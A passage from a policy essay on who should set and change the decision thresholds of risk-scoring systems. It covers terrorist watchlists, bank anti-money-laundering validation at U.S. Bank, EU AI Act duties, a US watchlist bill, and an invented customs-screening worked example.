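The agency that runs a system has a good claim to all five jobs. Its staff see the cases, know which kinds of tip turn out to be worthless, and can respond overnight to a new kind of attack. But the agency also takes the blame for missed cases, which affects how it spends its time as well as where it sets the threshold. According to Just Security, the oversight board confirmed that the government prioritizes collecting new terrorism information over reviewing old information that may be wrong. The agency should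 make the estimates and propose changes, but someone else should check the estimates and approve the changes.

The cost ratio is a value judgement, and voters can remove a minister but not a police chief or a software engineer. That is a serious argument for letting ministers set the ratio. It only works if voters know what ministers have chosen, and two American administrations changed ICE's detention tool without telling voters. Ministers are better suited to emergencies, when speed matters and the public is paying attention.

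A legislature debates in public, hears from both sides and can't easily rewrite a statute during a brief crisis. It is therefore the best body to set the cost ratio, but a poor one to adjust scores or approve routine changes. Apart from panic, its main weakness is that it answers only to voters. More than 99% of the people on the US terrorist watchlist are foreigners, who can't vote, so no member of Congress loses a seat because too many of them are listed.

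An independent regulator doesn't carry out the searches, so it is less likely to be the first blamed for a missed attacker. It can also employ statisticians. But a regulator can also be biased. American bank regulators punished banks for missing reports but never for unnecessary ones, which gave them a reason to report too much. A regulator that approves threshold changes should therefore have to publish both error rates. It also needs the power to do so, because the watchlist agencies stopped the oversight board from disclosing information similar to what they had previously let it release.

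Judges can make an agency give reasons, and they are harder to remove from office than regulators. But they are badly placed to choose the threshold, because almost everyone who sues over a watchlist is on it or fears being on it. The people whom a higher threshold would endanger are mostly unknown, and no lawyer represents them. Courts are more useful for hearing complaints and enforcing the procedure that others must follow when they change a threshold.

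Developers know better than anyone what their scores mean and can tell a buyer how many errors to expect at each setting. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, argues that they still shouldn't decide what failure rate is acceptable. Under the proposal, society would set that rate through public deliberation before the test, and the reasons would go into a record that regulators could audit and affected people could contest. OpenAI is both developer and operator, so its promise to reassess its thresholds leaves nearly the whole decision inside one company.

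People who have been wrongly flagged, and the groups that represent them, know the harm a false positive does, which is the side of the ratio that officials feel least. But people on a secret list can't choose a representative, and a group that speaks only for them has little reason to consider missed attacks. Wrongly flagged people and their groups should therefore have a right to give evidence before the legislature sets the ratio, but not a veto. They need more power in individual complaints. The oversight board suggested that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearances see classified evidence against their clients, although this would help only people who can find and pay such a lawyer.

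### Model validation in American banks

Banks already separate some of these jobs. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators issued in April 2026, recommends "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model throughout its life. The experts need to understand the model, be independent enough to criticise it and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

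Validation normally takes place before the bank first uses a model. If the need is urgent, the bank can start using the model sooner, but it should warn the people concerned about the model's limitations and either restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Validation also includes comparing the model's outputs with what later happened.

Testing cases just below the threshold, as U.S. Bank's staff once did, is especially informative. A security agency worried that its threshold is too low could instead follow up a sample of the cases just above it.

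U.S. Bank also shows how validation can fail, as FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes. In 2008 the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found that managers had not properly validated the monitoring software. Two years later it found that the person who had validated the software was also mainly responsible for it. Into 2013, the employee who managed the software was still preparing the validations and asking a colleague to review them. That year the chief compliance officer removed references to the alert limits from a presentation meant for the chief executive.

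FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, says it imposed a $185 million penalty on the bank and fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Fining people for hiding or stopping a test seems safer than fining them for missing a launderer, because it gives staff a reason to look for errors without giving them a reason to report every customer.

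The 2026 guidance is less demanding than its language suggests. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The anti-money-laundering rules that U.S. Bank broke required independent testing regardless of the guidance. The guidance also excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software. Some of U.S. Bank's capped alerts came from rules run against transaction data, so a bank with a similar system might argue that the guidance doesn't cover it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew a separate statement about anti-money-laundering models at the same time, and said that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

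### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act divides duties between a system's provider, usually its developer, and its deployer, such as a police force. The law directly requires only "high-risk" systems to be accurate, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, so an agency can't avoid that category by having an officer make the final decision.

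In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include law enforcement systems, according to the National Law Review, and biometric and migration systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

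It is unclear whether moving a threshold counts as a significant change. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission's AI Office was still working in June on guidelines about the related term "substantial modification". If moving a threshold doesn't count, an agency could lower the threshold on an old system several times before 2030 without triggering the new duties.

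The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers must state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The rule sets no minimum, and *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy either. A provider might therefore publish one impressive percentage, or error rates for a threshold the police don't use. Deployers and the public need both error rates at every setting the deployer can choose, much as Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported them for face searches.

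The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to override it and be made aware that users tend to trust such systems too much. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration and border control, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

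Under *Article 27* of the EU AI Act, public bodies must also assess the effect on people's rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to a regulator, except in some exceptional cases.

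Neither the threshold nor the cost ratio is on that list. The deployer must update the assessment when it considers that something on the list has changed, so the duty to update depends largely on its own judgment. A police force that lowered its threshold to get more leads, as Britain's police chiefs did, could decide that the risk of harm had not changed.

Most counterterrorism watchlists will fall outside the Act because, as the European Commission explains, it exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, it will be difficult to tell national security from public security. The status of some shared police databases may therefore be disputed.

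### A bill on changes to the watchlist

In the United States, the Watchlisting Advisory Council proposes changes to the watchlist rules without a vote in Congress. The *Terrorist Watchlist Modification Review Act* (H.R. 6563) would at least require the FBI to tell Congress about these changes. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 10 December 2025. It would cover the terrorist watchlist and the separate list of transnational criminals.

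The FBI would have to send the relevant committees a summary of any material change to the rules, including those for adding or removing people, within 30 days after the change takes effect. It would also have to hand over all current guidance within 30 days of a committee's request. Neither duty would let Congress block a change. The bill doesn't define "material", and if nominators gradually accepted weaker evidence under the same wording, there might be no change to report.

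The annual counts are the more useful part. The FBI would report how many people, and how many US persons, were on the terrorist watchlist on 1 January and 31 December. It would break down the US persons by No Fly and Selectee status, suspected organisation and nominating agency, and count those listed as exceptions to the reasonable suspicion standard. If an agency began to rely heavily on exceptions, committees would see that number rise even if the main standard had not changed.

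However, totals at the start and end of a year can't separate additions from removals. A list that gains 20,000 names and loses 20,000 looks the same as one that nobody has touched. The bill doesn't require data on what listed people later did, and it doesn't require the FBI to publish anything. It provides for only three reports, the first due on 31 January 2026.

That date passed without the bill becoming law. A May 2026 copy of its record on Congress.wiki shows no progress after the day Castro introduced it. According to the site, the main arguments against the bill are that detailed guidance could leak and that the reports would take up agencies' time. The risk of a leak is real, but the bill sends the material to a few committees, including the intelligence committees, which routinely handle secrets. Counting people on a computerised list by category shouldn't take much time.

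### A worked change request

A fuller design would combine a published cost ratio, a log of changes, measurements of both types of error, and an expiry date for emergency reductions. The example below uses invented numbers to show how these would work together.

Customs officers screen a million vehicles a year for illegal weapons. Software estimates the probability that each vehicle carries them, and officers search every vehicle whose probability is at or above the threshold. Parliament has decided that missing a vehicle with weapons is 99 times as bad as searching one without them, so the threshold is 1%. In a normal year, officers search 50,000 vehicles and find weapons in 1,500 of them.

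Then a man kills several people with a rifle that entered the country in a rented van. The software had scored the van at 0.7%. The agency asks to lower the threshold to 0.5% and records the request in a public log. The entry lists the old and new thresholds, the cost ratio that the new one implies (199), the expected extra searches (40,000 a year) and the agency's reason, that smugglers seem to have switched to rented vans.

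The minister approves the reduction the same day, but it can last only 45 days. During that time officers search about 5,000 vehicles that scored between 0.5% and 1%, and find weapons in 30 of them, or 0.6% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4% to 0.9%). At a ratio of 99, extra searches are worthwhile only if at least 1% of them find a weapon.

An independent validator checks the figures and refuses to make the reduction permanent. Over a full year, the reduction would catch another 240 vehicles with weapons and lead to 39,760 needless searches. If each needless search counts as one unit of harm, the reduction would prevent 23,760 units of harm and cause 39,760.

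The agency was right about the vans, though. Of the 5,000 vehicles, 500 were rented vans, and 15 of those (3%) carried weapons, compared with 0.3% of the other 4,500 vehicles. The validator therefore approves raising rented vans' scores above the existing threshold. This adds about 4,000 searches a year and finds about 120 more vehicles with weapons, which is half the increase expected from the original request, with a tenth of the added searches. Because the agency named the vans before it had the results, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence found by trying many groups. If an agency names a group only after seeing the results, the validator should ask for a fresh sample.

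Parliament could still decide that a ratio of 99 was too low. Members would then have to vote publicly for a higher one, knowing that the wider reduction would mean about 166 needless searches for each extra catch. If nobody acts, the threshold goes back to 1% on day 46.

Searching only flagged vehicles wouldn't reveal how many weapons the system misses, so officers also search 10,000 vehicles a year picked at random from the 910,000 that score below 0.5%. Suppose they find weapons in three. That suggests about 270 missed vehicles in this group, and about 510 in all when added to the 240 missed vehicles that scored between 0.5% and 1% before the vans' scores changed. The old system therefore missed roughly a quarter of the vehicles with weapons and flagged about 5% of the harmless ones for a search. The estimate of a quarter is very rough, because three finds in 10,000 are consistent with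 anything from about 60 to 800 missed vehicles in the low-scoring group. The random searches also delay nearly 10,000 harmless drivers a year.

Random sampling would be almost useless for terrorism screening. If 20 dangerous people are hidden among ten million travellers, a thorough investigation of 100,000 travellers chosen at random would most likely find none of them. A panel from outside the agency could judge a random mix of accepted and rejected nominations without knowing which were which. If the panel also re-judged some of the same files every year, an auditor could tell a change in the nominators' standard from a change in the panel's. This would measure how consistently the standard was applied, but not how many listed people are dangerous.

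When an emergency reduction in a watchlist's threshold expires, officials should also remove the names they added under it, unless those names meet the normal standard. Otherwise the list grows with each emergency, even though the written threshold returns to its old level.

| Part of the design | Who would be responsible | Tried or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Published cost ratio | Legislature | Proposed. Researchers report results at several ratios, but none of the agencies compared here publishes one. |
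| Published threshold | Agency | Tried for PATTERN and live facial recognition |
| Independent check of accuracy | Validator or regulator | Tried in banking and for British face searches |
| Log of changes with reasons | Agency | Proposed. H.R. 6563 would require only a summary for Congress. |
| Test of cases near the threshold | Agency, checked by the validator | Tried at U.S. Bank until 2012 |
| Random sample of unflagged cases | Agency, checked by the validator | Proposed for these systems. Laboratory tests of face searches measured both errors on volunteers. |
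| Automatic expiry of emergency reductions | Minister to start, validator or legislature to extend | Partly tried. EU judges require time limits when a country screens all flights within the EU. |

Staffing has to stay separate from the choice of threshold. *Operationalizing Fairness* treats the number of interventions as a goal to balance against safety and equity, which is reasonable when an agency can't handle every case. But if the threshold requires 50,000 searches and customs has the staff for only 30,000, the log should record a shortage of 20,000. Raising the threshold to hide the shortage would repeat what U.S. Bank did.

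### Gaming, panic and empty offices

An agency can usually publish its cost ratio, threshold and error rates while showing the inputs only to the validator. Security officials can object that smugglers will use whatever an agency publishes, which is a good reason to keep some of the inputs secret. If a bank announces that it flags every transfer of $10,000, a launderer will send $9,900. But a smuggler who learns that the threshold is 1% gains little without knowing how the software calculates the score. An agency can publish more when people can't easily change the facts behind a score, such as the past convictions that many prison and pretrial tools count.

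Legislators feel the same pressure as ministers after an attack, and the European Parliament accepted the screening of air passengers soon after one. A cost ratio fixed in a quiet year would give them something to defend, but they could still vote to change it. Making any reduction in the threshold expire automatically offers better protection, because the old threshold returns if legislators do nothing. Under ordinary rules, somebody has to sign the order that raises the threshold again, and that person takes the blame if an attack follows. With automatic expiry, nobody has to sign, although newspapers might still ask why nobody extended the reduction. The reduction should also be short. Belgium's parliament gave itself three years between reviews of the threat that justifies screening every passenger, which is too long for an emergency measure.

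A government can also dismiss the validator or leave its posts empty, as happened to most of the oversight board. The law could discourage this by requiring the validator's approval or a new statute before any reduction becomes permanent. A president who emptied the office would then lose the easiest way to lower the threshold. An agency could still ignore the law, so people harmed by an unapproved reduction would need the right to challenge it in court.

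For a bank or an AI company, the safeguard may have to work the other way. These companies pay for their own reviewers, so they can have reasons to raise a threshold and flag fewer cases. If the law restricted only reductions, such a company would benefit from a vacancy in the validator's office. An increase made to save staff time should therefore be the change that expires.
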